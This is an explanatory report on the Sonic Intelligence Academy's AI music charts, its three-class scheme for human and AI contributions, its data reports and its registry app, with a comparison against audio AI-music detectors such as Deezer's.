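# The Sonic Intelligence Academy (SIQA), its AI music charts and the first AI Music Awards

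## What is the Sonic Intelligence Academy?

The Sonic Intelligence Academy Inc. (SIQA) is a US company that ranks, registers and gives prizes to songs made wholly or partly with artificial intelligence. It has published weekly charts of such songs since January 2026. In September it opened a registry where artists record how they used AI, and on 13 November it held the first AI Music Awards in Los Angeles.

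Most of this music comes from music generators, programs that turn a written description into a finished recording with instruments and a singing voice. Suno is by far the most widely used. People often release these recordings under the name of an AI artist, a performer with an invented face and a generated voice. In late 2025 several AI artists reached the specialist charts of Billboard, the US music trade magazine. Wieduwilt reports in *AI music now has its own “Billboard charts”* that Breaking Rust reached number one on the Country Digital Song Sales chart with about 3,000 copies sold. Xania Monet, an R&B singer invented by the Mississippi poet Telisha "Nikki" Jones, became the first AI-based act on a Billboard radio chart.

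Record labels have sued AI companies for training their models on copyrighted works, and musicians worry that AI-generated songs keep human artists from getting heard and take work from singers, producers and engineers (Richwine and Ross, 2026, *New awards show celebrates AI music and its creators*, Reuters). In response, SIQA treats AI music as a separate category with its own charts and rules.

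### The company and its name

SIQA is a company with "Academy" in its name. It is easy to confuse with the Recording Academy, which runs the Grammys, because both give music awards by a vote of artists, but the two are separate organisations. The Recording Academy's chief executive, Harvey Mason Jr., told Boardroom, a sports and entertainment business outlet, that AI has creative potential but needs transparency and safeguards. Richwine and Ross call SIQA a company, but they also call its voters "members", which makes it sound like a professional association. Lawrence (2026), in *Xania Monet Wins Four at the First AI Music Awards*, describes the same voters as verified artists in the company's registry.

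SIQA's president is Timirah James, whom Lawrence saw fixing technical problems on the night of the awards. James seems to have come to the job from software. O'Reilly's *Timirah James* (2019), a conference biography, describes a technology evangelist (someone who promotes programming tools to other programmers) who founded TechniGal LA, a Los Angeles meetup for women exploring technology. By 2022 James was doing similar work on Apple's developer relations team, according to All Things Open's *Timirah James* (2022). James has some background in music too, since Faces of Open Source's *Timirah James* mentions a song called "Coderitis", about a love of technology. All three biographies are older than SIQA, so the evidence that they describe its president is the shared name and an online handle. The O'Reilly page lists @TimirahJ, and SIQA hosts its latest data report at an address under the name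 "timirahj".

Interspace Music's *Sonic Intelligence Academy Launches World’s First AI Music Charts* dates the company to 2025 and credits its founding to "a group of artists, technologists, designers, and developers", without naming them. It is unclear whether James was one of the group.

The main source on SIQA's funding is its press release of 10 September 2026, *Inaugural AI Music Awards Coming to Los Angeles This November* (2026). It gives the company's full legal name and describes the company as "backed by 1517 Fund", a venture capital firm that invests in young companies. It does not state how much 1517 Fund invested, when it invested or what share of the company it holds.

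How SIQA earns its living is also unclear. It offers five things:

- weekly charts, to which creators submit songs through an account;
- data reports on AI music, free to anyone who signs up;
- the SIQA Verified Registry;
- SIQA Verified, an iPhone app that recognises a song and shows how its registry entry describes the use of AI;
- the yearly summit and awards, if the company repeats them.

In the release, SIQA pitches the registry to record labels, distributors and streaming services, which would be the obvious paying customers, but it mentions no price or customer. The only support it names is sponsorship of the awards by a group of music and technology companies, including Deepgram, which sells the software behind talking AI products. That is slightly at odds with how SIQA first presented itself in January, as independent of major labels, streaming services and AI companies. Wieduwilt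 quotes its description of itself as "a neutral, standards-focused institution". SIQA still calls itself independent in the September release, but no longer specifies of whom.

Much of this account comes only from SIQA, including the founding year, the founders' occupations, the backing of 1517 Fund and the claim to have launched the first AI music charts. The two January articles largely repeat the company's statements. Reuters independently confirms that SIQA is a company, that it created charts and tools for identifying AI songs, and that the ceremony took place. Lawrence also reported from the ceremony for the AI music newsletter Zinstrel, which is not a wholly detached observer because its *AI Record Labels Are Proliferating. But What Are They?* carries a regular feature on SIQA's weekly chart.

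The company's public history is short:

- **2025:** A group of unnamed founders sets up SIQA, by its own account.
- **30 January 2026:** SIQA launches two weekly charts, the Top 100 AI Songs and the Top 100 AI Covers.
- **April 2026:** It publishes its first data report, on 1,551 songs that 828 artists had submitted since the launch.
- **10 September 2026:** It opens the registry, releases the app and publishes a second report, on 1,743 submissions from 886 artists.
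- **12 November 2026:** It holds the SIQA Summit, a day of panels at which it also hands out six awards.
- **13 November 2026:** It presents 20 more at the AI Music Awards ceremony.

### How a creator makes an AI song

Jones's method is fairly typical and starts with the lyrics. Jones has for years written poems about personal experiences and those of friends and relatives, and pastes them into Suno as lyrics, according to Stereogum's *Creator Of Billboard-Charting AI Artist Xania Monet Reveals Herself*. Other creators use ChatGPT, mostly for lyrics. It was involved in about a fifth of the songs in SIQA's first report, according to a summary by The AI Musicpreneur, Wieduwilt's website for people who make music with AI. A creator can also have the music generator write the lyrics from a one-line request.

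The next step is the prompt, a short description of the sound that covers the genre, mood and kind of voice. Suno produces a complete recording from the lyrics and prompt in one go. The creator does not have to write a melody, play an instrument or sing.

Creators often do not release the first version they generate. The program makes some of its choices at random, so the same lyrics and prompt give a different song each time, and Jones keeps generating until a version sounds right. Presenters and winners at the awards spoke of hours of prompting. Wieduwilt puts the price of a generated track at about one and a half cents, compared with thousands of dollars for a conventional recording. For a creator who has not written the lyrics, choosing among versions may be the largest part of the work.

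Some creators then edit what they have chosen by rearranging sections, replacing the voice or mixing the sound in a studio program. It is hard to tell from SIQA's figures how many do this. For 717 songs submitted in March 2026, creators reported using AI for the voice in 66.2% of songs, for composition in 64.3%, for lyrics in 40.3%, for mixing and mastering (the final balancing of the sound) in 19.8% and for arrangement in 15.3%. The same report found that Suno was used in 90.4% of songs, which is hard to reconcile with these figures because Suno normally produces voice, tune and arrangement together. Many creators may use it only for backing tracks under their own singing, or they may have ticked only the boxes that seemed most important. The data come from what creators disclosed, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

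Finally, the creator sends the song to a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to Spotify, Apple Music and other streaming services. DistroKid handled 75.8% of the songs in SIQA's first report. It accepts AI music, requires creators to disclose it and runs its own automatic detection. CD Baby rejects AI-generated content but still handled 2.1%, so some creators either got past its rule or thought it did not apply to them. The song then appears under the AI artist's name, and listeners may never learn who made it. Jones has given television interviews about Xania Monet, while the person behind the AI rapper Slime Dot remains anonymous.

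### The three classes

SIQA sorts songs by how the work was split between human and machine. The AI Musicpreneur's *SIQA classification framework* reproduces the company's definitions word for word.

A song is **Fully AI-Generated** if its melody, lyrics, production and arrangement were all "generated entirely by AI". The person only writes prompts, steers the program and chooses among its results. For example, someone might ask Suno for a slow soul ballad about leaving home, listen to ten versions and release the best one.

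**AI-Assisted** covers songs in which "a human fulfills one or more core creative roles and AI fulfills others". The human might produce the track and use AI vocals, or sing over an AI production. "Let Me Be" by The Second Voice won the award in this class in November.

A song is a **Human + AI Hybrid** if the singing comes from an AI copy of the artist's own voice, a practice called "self-voice cloning". Everything else in the song may be human or generated. The clearest case is "Aftercare" by the British musician Imogen Heap, who built a voice model from recordings made throughout a long career and spent hundreds of hours refining its output.

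Xania Monet's songs have features of both the Fully AI-Generated and AI-Assisted categories. Jones writes the words, and Suno generates the tune, the instruments and the voice. The songs fit several parts of the Fully AI-Generated definition, which describes songs where the artist played no traditional instrument, performed no vocal and composed no arrangement by hand. But the definition also requires the lyrics to come from AI, and SIQA's examples of AI-Assisted work include "human songwriting with AI production and vocals". So a song with human lyrics and everything else generated is AI-Assisted.

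That leaves open how much of the lyric a person has to write. SIQA asks for "a significant combination" of human and AI contributions and sets no minimum. Wieduwilt, who uses the framework to classify artists on The AI Musicpreneur, has had to add a rule that original human writing, even a diary entry, makes a song AI-Assisted, including when ChatGPT shapes it into verses. This seems a reasonable reading, but the rule is Wieduwilt's, not SIQA's. Under it, two songs that sound equally artificial can land in different classes because of a text that the listener cannot trace.

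The Hybrid class has a different problem. Its full name, "Human + AI Hybrid", suggests an even mixture, which is not what its definition says. The AI Musicpreneur's summary of the first report describes the class in one place as "equal parts human work and AI generation" and in another as cloning one's own voice. Creators may have been confused too, since they placed 33.0% of the songs in that report in the Hybrid class, which is a lot for a technique that requires a model of one's own voice. At least one song was also labeled inconsistently. "Influence", by Eric Bellinger's AI artist Aries Ivory with Bellinger as guest, appeared in the first report as AI-Assisted but won the award for best Hybrid song in November. Either SIQA reclassified it or the awards applied the label differently.

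SIQA (2026) prominently states on the page for its second report that 86% of submissions "involve meaningful human creative contribution". The equivalent figure in the first report, 81%, was roughly the share of songs outside the Fully AI-Generated class. Under SIQA's definitions, a Hybrid song counts towards that share even if a machine wrote the words and music and the artist supplied only the voice that the model imitates. An AI-Assisted song counts if a person wrote the lyrics and a machine produced every sound on the recording. It is debatable whether such contributions are meaningful, and people who think of musicianship mainly as playing and singing will probably disagree with SIQA.

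## How do SIQA's charts work, and what do their figures show?

SIQA publishes two weekly charts, the Top 100 AI Songs for original songs and the Top 100 AI Covers for new versions of existing ones. Both compare AI songs only with each other, so a number one can still have a small audience by pop music standards. In April 2026, Oliver Schusser, a vice president at Apple Music, said AI-generated music made up less than 0.5% of listening on the service, according to *Top 5 AI Music News* (Wieduwilt, 2026).

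The company also compiles data reports from its submissions and rankings. These give a reasonably good picture of the songs submitted to SIQA, but they are much weaker evidence about AI music in general because creators choose whether to submit.

### How a song gets onto a chart

A creator signs in to SIQA's website and submits a song that is already on streaming services. SIQA then checks whether it is eligible. Wieduwilt lists three conditions:

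- The creator must disclose which generative tools and models went into the song.
- The credits must name what people contributed as well as what machines did.
- The song must not use a cloned or simulated voice of a real public figure, living or dead.

Interspace Music adds that a submission must accurately represent the identity of the artist or performers. That probably rules out passing a song off as someone else's work. It is less likely to require creators to give their real names, since many work behind an invented performer.

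The review determines only whether a song can enter the charts. The song's rank then depends on how much attention it gets. Wieduwilt says SIQA looks at streaming, video, social platforms and airplay, while Interspace Music mentions only the first three.

Neither article explains how much each kind of data counts, though the weighting can decide which song comes first. Suppose one song has 100,000 streams and 10,000 video views, and another has 60,000 streams and 100,000 views. If a view counts for a tenth of a stream, the first song wins by 101,000 points to 70,000. If a view counts as much as a stream, the second wins by 160,000 to 110,000. Billboard states its ratio between free and paid streams, and *Free Streams Count More on Billboard Charts, YouTube Returns* (Houghton, 2026) gives the current ratio as 1:1.5. SIQA's FAQ page about its charts is the first place for creators to look for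 its weights.

"Jag vet, du är inte min", by an AI artist called Jacub, topped Sweden's Spotify ranking before the country's official chart excluded it, as Milmo (2026) reports in *Partly AI-generated folk-pop hit barred from Sweden's official charts*. It had more than 6 million Spotify streams, but it peaked at number two on SIQA's chart and stayed there for only four weeks, according to The AI Musicpreneur. Thompsxn Therapy, a gospel act from Houston with about 405,000 monthly listeners on Spotify, was number one for seven weeks. Jacub's song was already a hit in mid-January, so it could have been fading by the time SIQA started counting. But without the weights, an outsider can't tell whether the ranking reflects timing, activity on other platforms or something else.

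Fake plays are another problem for AI music charts. The streaming service Deezer flags 85% of the streams of AI songs on its platform as fraudulent and pays nothing for them, Wieduwilt reports. SIQA has an anti-fraud policy, and a good one would matter more for its charts than for most. In *9 in 10 commercially released AI tracks in Q1 2026 came from Suno*, Wieduwilt quotes Michael Nash of Universal Music Group complaining that 2,500 downloads at 99 cents can produce a number one on a sales chart. Combining several kinds of data should make a chart harder to buy in this way, as long as most of the data come from real listeners.

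### Why cloned voices are both banned and allowed

SIQA bans cloned voices of public figures such as Frank Sinatra, but a Human + AI Hybrid can use a clone of the artist's own voice. The press release of September 2026 gives "vocal cloning" as its example of a Hybrid without mentioning that the voice must be the artist's own.

Read literally, the ban would also exclude famous singers who clone their own voices, such as Imogen Heap. But SIQA placed Heap's "Aftercare" at number 76, so it evidently applies the ban only to clones of other people's voices.

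Private people are less clearly protected. As Wieduwilt and Interspace Music describe it, the rule would not stop a creator from cloning the voice of a neighbour or a little-known session singer. A song made this way could not be a Hybrid, and The AI Musicpreneur considers cloning without consent to be outside SIQA's framework altogether. The requirement to represent performers accurately might also exclude such a song.

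Wieduwilt's January article links the ban to the NO FAKES Act and describes the act as if it already protected artists. It was still a bill in April, when members of the Recording Academy lobbied Congress to pass it. The bill would give people a federal property right over their voice and likeness. That right is broader than a ban on copying public figures.

### Are these "AI-only" charts?

Every song on SIQA's charts involves AI, but AI did not make the whole of every song. In the first quarter, creators classed 48.4% of their submissions as AI-Assisted, 33.0% as Hybrid and 19.2% as Fully AI-Generated. Calling the charts "AI-only", or "dedicated exclusively to AI-generated music" as Interspace Music does, can therefore mislead. Richwine and Ross describe the songs at the awards as made "at least partly with AI", which also suits the charts better.

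(The three percentages add up to 100.6%, which is too much for rounding to explain. The excess is about nine songs, so perhaps a few had two labels or one of the figures contains a typing error.)

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the 19.2% figure. It leaves out songs like Xania Monet's, in which only the lyrics are human. Creators also choose the label themselves, and those who hope to own a song have some reason to avoid the lowest class, which describes it as entirely machine-made. The US Copyright Office decided in January 2025 that AI output without meaningful human authorship can't be copyrighted.

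It is also unclear how much AI a song needs to qualify. The AI-Assisted definition requires AI to fill a creative role, but it doesn't settle whether using AI to master a song that people wrote, played and sang would count.

### The first-quarter report

The 1,551 songs in SIQA's first report came from 57 countries. The report's date and the period it covers both need some checking.

The AI Musicpreneur's long summary dates the report to 15 April 2026, but two of Wieduwilt's news articles on the same website date it to 20 April. Most likely, SIQA published the report on the 15th and the website's news coverage followed on the 20th.

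The length of the period affects the findings, although those two dates do not. Wieduwilt, in *Female-presenting artists lead AI music charts in Q1 2026, SIQA data shows*, writes that the chart figures cover 13 weeks. This can't be right for charts that began on 30 January, because a chart published every Friday would have appeared only nine times by 31 March. The long summary also gives nine chart cycles. The number 13 probably came from the length of a calendar quarter. The songs chart therefore had about 900 positions to fill (100 a week for nine weeks), not 1,300.

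R&B and soul made up 31.7% of submissions, followed by pop (12.4%), hip-hop (10.9%), rock and alternative (10.7%), country (9.9%), gospel (8.7%) and electronic music (5.5%). For three of these, the summary also gives a share of chart positions:

| Genre | Share of submissions | Share of chart positions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&B/Soul | 31.7% | 41.4% | 1.3 |
| Gospel/Christian | 8.7% | 21.2% | 2.4 |
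| Hip-hop/Rap | 10.9% | 1.0% | 0.1 |
| All others (by subtraction) | 48.7% | 36.4% | 0.7 |

R&B did even better in the top ten, with 57.1% of places. This figure is slightly odd, because nine weekly top tens have 90 places in total, and no whole number out of 90 comes to 57.1%. The summary refers elsewhere to "verified" chart positions, so SIQA may have left out places whose details it had not confirmed. It is also unclear whether any of these percentages include the covers chart.

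The summary is inconsistent on several smaller points. Olivia B. Moore's climb from number ten to number two is listed as taking five weeks in one place and nine in another, and Australia's share of submissions appears as both 1.2% and 2.1%. These discrepancies don't affect the main findings, but they are a reason to be careful with the exact numbers.

### Who sends songs to SIQA?

Suno accounted for 90.4% of the submitted songs. The next most common tool that produces sound was BandLab, a music-making app, with 3.6%, and the music generators ElevenLabs and Udio each had less than 1%. Wieduwilt's headline gives Suno's share as nine in ten commercially released AI songs, but the article itself limits the figure to artists who submitted to SIQA's charts.

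Deezer alone was receiving about 75,000 AI songs a day in April, which is 48 times the 1,551 that SIQA received in nine weeks. A random sample of 1,551 songs would still put Suno's share within about 1.5 percentage points of the true figure, but SIQA's songs came from creators who had heard of the company, wanted a place on its chart and were willing to disclose their use of AI. People who upload thousands of songs to collect royalties, or who pass off AI songs as their own playing, have little reason to take part. If those groups prefer other tools, Suno's true share could be much lower.

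Suno probably leads the market by a long way, since Wieduwilt reports that it has 2 million paying subscribers and generates about 7 million songs a day. Udio's share is low because it stopped letting users download their songs after it signed deals with major labels. Without downloads, they can't release songs on streaming services and have nothing to submit. The 90.4% is thus a reasonable estimate for ambitious creators who are open about using AI, most of them American, but a poor one for AI music as a whole.

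Submissions were heavily skewed towards the US, which supplied 68.3% of them. The UK and Canada supplied 5.4% each, Germany 3.2% and South Africa 2.1%. The other 52 countries sent fewer than five songs each on average, so the total of 57 countries is a poor measure of how popular AI music is outside the US.

### Does gospel really do better?

The AI Musicpreneur calls gospel "the highest-converting genre", and Lawrence repeated the finding in November, calling gospel the biggest overperformer on SIQA's charts. Gospel made up 8.7% of submissions but held 21.2% of chart positions, about 2.4 times the share it would have held if every genre had charted in proportion to its submissions.

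The ratio of 2.4 doesn't show how many gospel songs charted. Creators submitted about 135 gospel songs, and gospel filled about 191 positions, assuming that the percentages refer to all 900 positions on the songs chart. A song fills a new position every week it stays, so 21 songs that lasted all nine weeks could account for nearly all of gospel's positions, even if the other 114 never charted. It is equally possible that all 135 charted for a week or two each. The ratio would be the same in both cases, but a new gospel songwriter would have very different prospects.

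The top of the chart was quite stable. Only 28 artists appeared in the top ten over the nine weeks, and 11 of them (39%) held places for three weeks or more. If each artist had only one song there at a time, the other 17 could have filled at most 34 of the 90 places, leaving at least 56 (more than 60%) for the 11. Some artists had several songs on the chart at once, and Xania Monet had three in a single week.

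Hip-hop's poor result is even more fragile. Its 1.0% of positions is about nine places, which one song could have filled by staying on the chart for the whole period. Two more such songs would have tripled its share. The AI Musicpreneur concludes that audiences don't engage with AI hip-hop on a large scale, which may be true, but nine places are weak evidence for it.

Self-selection affects the other half of the ratio, the share of submissions. If gospel creators had submitted another 100 songs with almost no listeners, gospel's share of submissions would have been 14.2% and the ratio would have fallen to 1.5, with no change in the chart or in what listeners did. A high ratio could therefore mean that listeners love AI gospel, or that gospel creators are pickier about what they submit. Timing matters too, since a song submitted in early February had more weeks to collect positions than one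 submitted in late March.

The ratio does show that gospel had a large presence on the chart relative to the number of songs submitted. In two of the weeks it held nine of the top 20 places. The AI Musicpreneur explains this by saying that religious communities are loyal listeners and may care less about whether a singer is real. This is plausible, but SIQA's figures don't test it. A better measure would compare gospel with other genres on the share of submitted songs that reached the chart and the typical number of weeks they stayed there.

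### Do women do better than on Billboard?

Female-presenting artists held 37.2% of SIQA's chart positions in the first quarter, and male-presenting artists held 35.2%. The remaining 27.6% presumably belonged to groups, mixed collaborations and acts that SIQA could not place. Wieduwilt compares the 37.2% with the 20–30% that women have typically held on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, and suggests that AI tools may remove barriers women have faced. SIQA called the result "unprecedented in traditional chart data".

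Female-presenting artists held only about 18 more of the 900 chart positions than men, with 37.2% (about 335) against 35.2% (about 317). Two songs that stayed on the chart for all nine weeks would account for the difference. The top ten changed much more, from two female-presenting artists in the second week to seven in the ninth, or six according to another part of The AI Musicpreneur's summary. That is still a change of only four or five places, on a chart where a few artists stay for a long time.

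The gap with Billboard is bigger, but Billboard's figure is a percentage of artists, while SIQA's is a percentage of weekly positions. Wieduwilt's most specific source is the Annenberg Inclusion Initiative, a research group at the University of Southern California, which found that women were 30% of the artists on Billboard's year-end Hot 100 in 2022. Women's share of artists can differ widely from their share of positions. If a chart has three women whose songs each last nine weeks and seven men whose songs each last four, women are 30% of the artists but hold 49% of the positions.

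"Female-presenting" describes the AI artist, whose creator could be of any gender. Xania Monet's creator, Telisha Jones, is a woman, but a man can also give a song a female voice by asking for one. The Annenberg figure covers real performers. To assess whether AI helps women get past record executives and expensive studios, we would need the number of women among the creators, which SIQA's percentages don't provide. They may show mainly that AI songs with female voices do well, which has little to do with equal opportunity.

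The share of songs submitted by female-presenting artists is also missing. Holding 37.2% of positions would be a good result if they sent in 30% of the songs, but a poor one if they sent in 50%. Differences in genre could also explain part of the gap, because R&B fills 41.4% of SIQA's chart and female voices may be more common in R&B than in other genres.

Wieduwilt acknowledges that the sample is small and that early users of AI music tools may include more women in some genres. A larger sample would not help with the mismatch between chart positions and artists, or between invented singers and real ones.

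### What changed by August?

SIQA published its second report in September. Although SIQA calls it a mid-year report, it covers 1 April to 20 August, a period more than twice as long as the first report covered.

| | First report | Mid-year report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 January to 31 March | 1 April to 20 August |
| Chart weeks | 9 | 20 |
| Submissions | 1,551 | 1,743 |
| Submissions per chart week | 172 | 87 |
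| Artists | 828 | 886 |
| Countries | 57 | 54 |
| Songs with human creative contribution, by SIQA's measure | 81% | 86% |
| Longest run at number one | 7 weeks | 14 weeks |

The weekly rate of submissions fell by about half, although the totals suggest that SIQA grew slightly. Some decline was likely, since creators could enter their back catalogue only once, when the charts opened. But they submitted at least 717 songs in March, or about 160 a week, so the rate was still high in the second month. SIQA may have become stricter about what it accepts, or creators may have lost interest. The drop doesn't mean that people were making less AI music, but it fits poorly with SIQA's description of AI music as a category that is taking off.

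SIQA also reports that international growth is accelerating, although submissions came from three fewer countries than before. Both can be true if a few countries outside the US sent in many more songs. The UK, which had tied with Canada in the first report, was now clearly second.

The share of Fully AI-Generated songs appears to have dropped from about 19% to 14%. Creators may be doing more of the work themselves, they may have learned which label is more useful, or the people who enter fully generated songs may have stopped submitting. SIQA's figures don't show which of these explains the drop.

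R&B still led the submissions, but gospel nearly doubled its share and overtook R&B in the top ten. If the doubling refers to submissions, gospel rose from 8.7% to roughly 17%. Its ratio of chart share to submission share would then fall to about 1.2 unless its chart share rose as well. Gospel could therefore look less successful by the measure that drew attention to it, even as it became more popular with creators. The two shares are also harder to compare in the second period, because songs from February and March could still be on the chart in April without anyone submitting them again.

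Better-known artists also charted. An artist with Warner Music, one of the three major record companies, was number one for fourteen weeks in a row, and the rappers Tyga and Fenix Flexin appeared on the songs chart. A song at number one for fourteen weeks fills 14 of the period's 200 top-ten places, or 7%. If gospel and R&B were close, one or two such songs could have decided which genre ranked higher.

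## How does SIQA establish whether a song was made with AI?

SIQA mostly relies on artists to say whether they used AI. An artist enters a song in the SIQA Verified Registry and states how they used AI, and the SIQA Verified app shows the result to anyone who plays the song to an iPhone. Nothing in SIQA's announcement of the two tools suggests that either one examines the sound for signs of AI. Streaming services such as Deezer use AI-music detectors, which estimate from the sound alone whether a recording came from a music generator.

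Both approaches exist because people can't reliably tell AI music from human compositions by ear. Even professional musicians did only slightly better than chance, according to *Unmasking AI Music*, a University of Chicago article about a detector its researchers built. Ordinary listeners also seem to underestimate how much AI music they play. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 74% of streaming users don't think they have fully AI-generated songs in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data put the share who have them at 57%. If both figures describe the same people, at least 31% are mistaken (74 + 57 − 100).

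### What happens when an artist registers a song?

Suppose a poet writes some lyrics, has Suno generate everything else and registers the song. SIQA's announcement covers only part of what happens next:

| Step | What SIQA announced | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The artist registers the song, which receives one of SIQA's three classes | The questions on the form, and whether the artist or SIQA picks the class |
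| Evidence | Nothing | Whether the artist must supply lyric drafts, studio files or a history of what Suno generated |
| Check | The song counts as "verified" | Who checks it, and against what |
| Record | The song's origin and AI involvement | Whether the entry names the tools or the human creator |
| False declaration | Nothing | Penalties, corrections and appeals |

The registry form may resemble the one for SIQA's charts, where submitters list the tools used and the human contributions. The website links to an anti-fraud policy that might cover false declarations, but SIQA doesn't mention the policy in the announcement. False entries could misinform listeners and also affect the AI Music Awards, because registered artists vote in them.

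It is unclear what SIQA means by "verified". In the announcement, SIQA writes that the registry "lets artists register and verify their work", which suggests that the artists do the verifying. On the page for its mid-year report, SIQA calls the 1,743 chart submissions "verified" but describes its data as "creator-disclosed". SIQA may only be confirming that an account belongs to a certain artist, or its staff may examine each song. A listener who sees the word in the app can't tell which.

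Relying on declarations is common in the music industry. ARIA, the Australian trade body that compiles the country's official charts, has excluded wholly AI-generated songs since the chart of 31 August. It identifies them by declaration rather than with a detector, according to an Interspace Music headline reproduced on the outlet's page *SubmitHub AI Music Detector Finds 31% of Artists Deny AI Use*.

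Some organisations give more detail about their checks. The distributor MusicHub rejects recordings that break its AI policy and gives artists seven days to appeal with a disclosure form and supporting evidence. The Musical Form Institute's *Recording Production Certification and Public Registry* certifies recordings made without generative AI, roughly the reverse of what SIQA's registry does. The institute reviews each recording against a published standard and charges $2 a song after the first two submissions. But the review it recommends normally skips AI screening and relies on the artist's signed statement.

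SIQA's registry also can't certify that a song is free of AI. The announcement lists only three possible results, all of which involve AI, so a song made entirely by people doesn't fit any of them. If a song isn't in the registry, it may have been made entirely by people, or it may be an AI song whose creator never registered it.

### How does the app recognise a song?

The app uses audio fingerprinting, which SIQA compares to Shazam, the well-known app that names a song playing nearby. SIQA doesn't describe its own version in the announcement, but the standard method, which Shazam's co-founder Avery Wang published in 2003, has four steps:

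1. **Spectrogram.** The program cuts the sound into short slices and measures how strong each frequency is in each slice. The result is a kind of map, with time along one side and pitch along the other.
2. **Prominent peaks.** It keeps only the points that are stronger than their surroundings and discards the rest. These peaks tend to survive background noise and poor loudspeakers.
3. **Hashes.** It pairs peaks that are close together and turns each pair into a short code, called a hash. For example, one hash might stand for a peak at 1,000 hertz followed 0.3 seconds later by one at 1,500 hertz.
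4. **Database match.** It looks up the hashes in a database of known recordings and checks whether they occur in the same order and with the same spacing.

The last step makes the method reliable. For example, a clip might contain three hashes at 1, 2.5 and 4 seconds that the database lists at 61, 62.5 and 64 seconds into a song. Each hash comes exactly 60 seconds later in the song than in the clip, so the clip almost certainly comes from that song, starting at the one-minute mark. Another song might contain the same three hashes by coincidence, but the time differences would vary. Real clips produce many more than three hashes, which makes a coincidence even less likely.

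Changing a song's speed or pitch moves the peaks and can defeat the basic method. More elaborate systems tolerate such changes. Pex, for example, advertises in *Music identification capabilities* that it can match recordings played at half or double speed or shifted by an octave. Fingerprint matching also routinely fails on short clips, according to A2IM's *Member Spotlight SonicOrigin*, which profiles a company that sells another way to track recordings. It is unknown how well SIQA's app handles either problem.

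After SIQA's app matches a song, it looks up the song's registry entry and displays the class listed there. The fingerprint only identifies the recording, and all the information about AI comes from the entry. If the artist wrongly registered a song as AI-Assisted, the app will identify the song correctly but show the wrong class. If nobody registered the song, the app has no class to show, even if AI generated all of it. Pex sells its AI detector separately from its recording matching because the two do different jobs.

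A missing result could easily mislead people. Apple Music has a similar problem with the AI tags it introduced in early 2026, which labels and distributors fill in themselves. Anthony (2026) points out in *Apple’s New AI Transparency Tags Could Make the Situation Worse* that Apple takes a missing tag to mean that no AI was used. Anthony writes for the Musical Form Institute, which sells a competing kind of certification, but the objection is sound. SIQA could avoid the problem by having its app show "not registered" for such songs, and perhaps it already does.

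Coverage is the app's biggest limitation. SIQA hasn't announced how many songs are in the registry, but its charts received 3,294 submissions over the two periods its reports cover. Even if creators registered all of them, that would be fewer AI songs than Deezer receives in an hour.

### How do AI-music detectors work?

A detector can assess a song it hasn't analysed before because it looks for traces that music generators leave in the sound, many of them too subtle for people to hear. IRCAM, the French music research institute, describes a detector from its commercial arm that analyses the raw waveform, without tags or other information about the recording, and returns a probability that AI generated the song.

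A score of "93% human" means the program estimates a 93% probability that people made the recording. It doesn't mean that AI made the other 7% of the song.

Darius Afchar and colleagues at Deezer tested such a detector in *Detecting music deepfakes is easy but actually hard* (2024). They ran real recordings through autoencoders, programs that compress sound into a code and then rebuild it. Many music generators use the rebuilding half to produce their final sound. The researchers trained a detector to distinguish the originals from the rebuilt copies. Because both versions contained the same music, the detector couldn't rely on style and had to learn the traces left by the rebuilding.

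The detector was right 99.8% of the time, but only on audio like its training data. It did much worse on some altered audio, such as recordings with a shifted pitch, and on the output of autoencoders it hadn't encountered. The test also used rebuilt copies of real songs, so 99.8% is not its accuracy on new songs from Suno. Detectors and generators have both changed since 2024, but detectors probably still do worse on unfamiliar audio, because they learn from examples and new generators can leave different traces.

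Even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes on a large streaming service. Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI songs a day by October 2026, according to Wikitree's *Deezer, 하루 9만 곡 밀려드는 AI 음악 검색서 지운다* (송, 2026). In April it was receiving 75,000 a day, which was 44% of uploads, according to ArtistDirect's *Global Music Industry Launches AI-Generated Music Labels* (2026). By July more than half of uploads were AI songs, Paste's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026) reports. So Deezer probably receives somewhat fewer than 90,000 human songs a day. A detector that got 0.2% of those wrong would falsely flag up to 180 a day, or about 65,000 a year.

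Deezer's counts come from its own detector, so they include songs it wrongly flagged and leave out AI songs it missed. The University of Chicago researchers independently estimated AI's share of weekly releases at close to 50%, which suggests that Deezer's figures are about right. AI songs account for only 1–3% of listening on Deezer, far less than their number would suggest.

Deezer keeps songs it detects as AI-generated out of its recommendations. It has detected more than 42 million since the detector's launch, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Deezer also plans to let users hide fully AI-generated songs from search results before the end of the year. The filter won't cover songs made with some help from AI, which chief executive Alexis Lanternier said are harder to detect (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand*,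 2026).

### What does each method catch?

The poet from the earlier example correctly registers the song as AI-Assisted, and the app recognises the song and shows that class. Deezer's detector would probably flag it as fully AI-generated, because a machine produced all of the sound and the detector can't identify who wrote the words. A listener who checks both will see two different labels, although each is correct by its own system's standards.

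In July, a group of music trade bodies announced a third set of labels, voluntary tags for streaming services. FIMI's *Music community introduces new labeling program to distinguish Generative AI* describes the tags as separating wholly AI recordings from those in which human artists used AI in limited ways. According to ArtistDirect, a song counts as "AI-Generated" if AI supplied the lead vocal or the main instrumental part. The poet's song is therefore "AI-Generated" under the industry's tags and "AI-Assisted" under SIQA's. Imogen Heap's "Aftercare" might also be "AI-Generated" if the industry counts a clone of a singer's own voice as an AI vocal.

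SIQA's registry and app can't identify a creator who generates hundreds of songs and never registers any. A detector probably can, especially if the songs come from Suno, which detector developers have good reason to study. The creator would be more likely to evade detection by running the songs through effects or using an obscure generator. People who want to hide their use of AI have little reason to join a registry of AI music, so a voluntary registry will miss most of the people whom listeners and streaming services worry about.

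A creator who registers but understates the use of AI is harder to catch by either method. There are several ways to do this, and a detector helps with only some of them:

- **Lying about the lyrics.** A creator has ChatGPT write the words, claims them and registers a Fully AI-Generated song as AI-Assisted. A detector that analyses sound can't catch the lie. Dated drafts might help, though a creator could fake those too.
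- **Lying about the voice.** A creator uses one of Suno's voices but registers the song as a Human + AI Hybrid, the class for a clone of one's own voice. A detector would find an artificial voice, which is just what the class leads one to expect. SIQA would have to compare the song with a recording of the creator really singing.
- **Lying about the playing.** A creator claims to have produced a backing track that Suno generated. A detector could expose this if it can analyse the instruments separately from the vocals, but mixtures of human and AI sound are the cases that Lanternier calls harder to detect.

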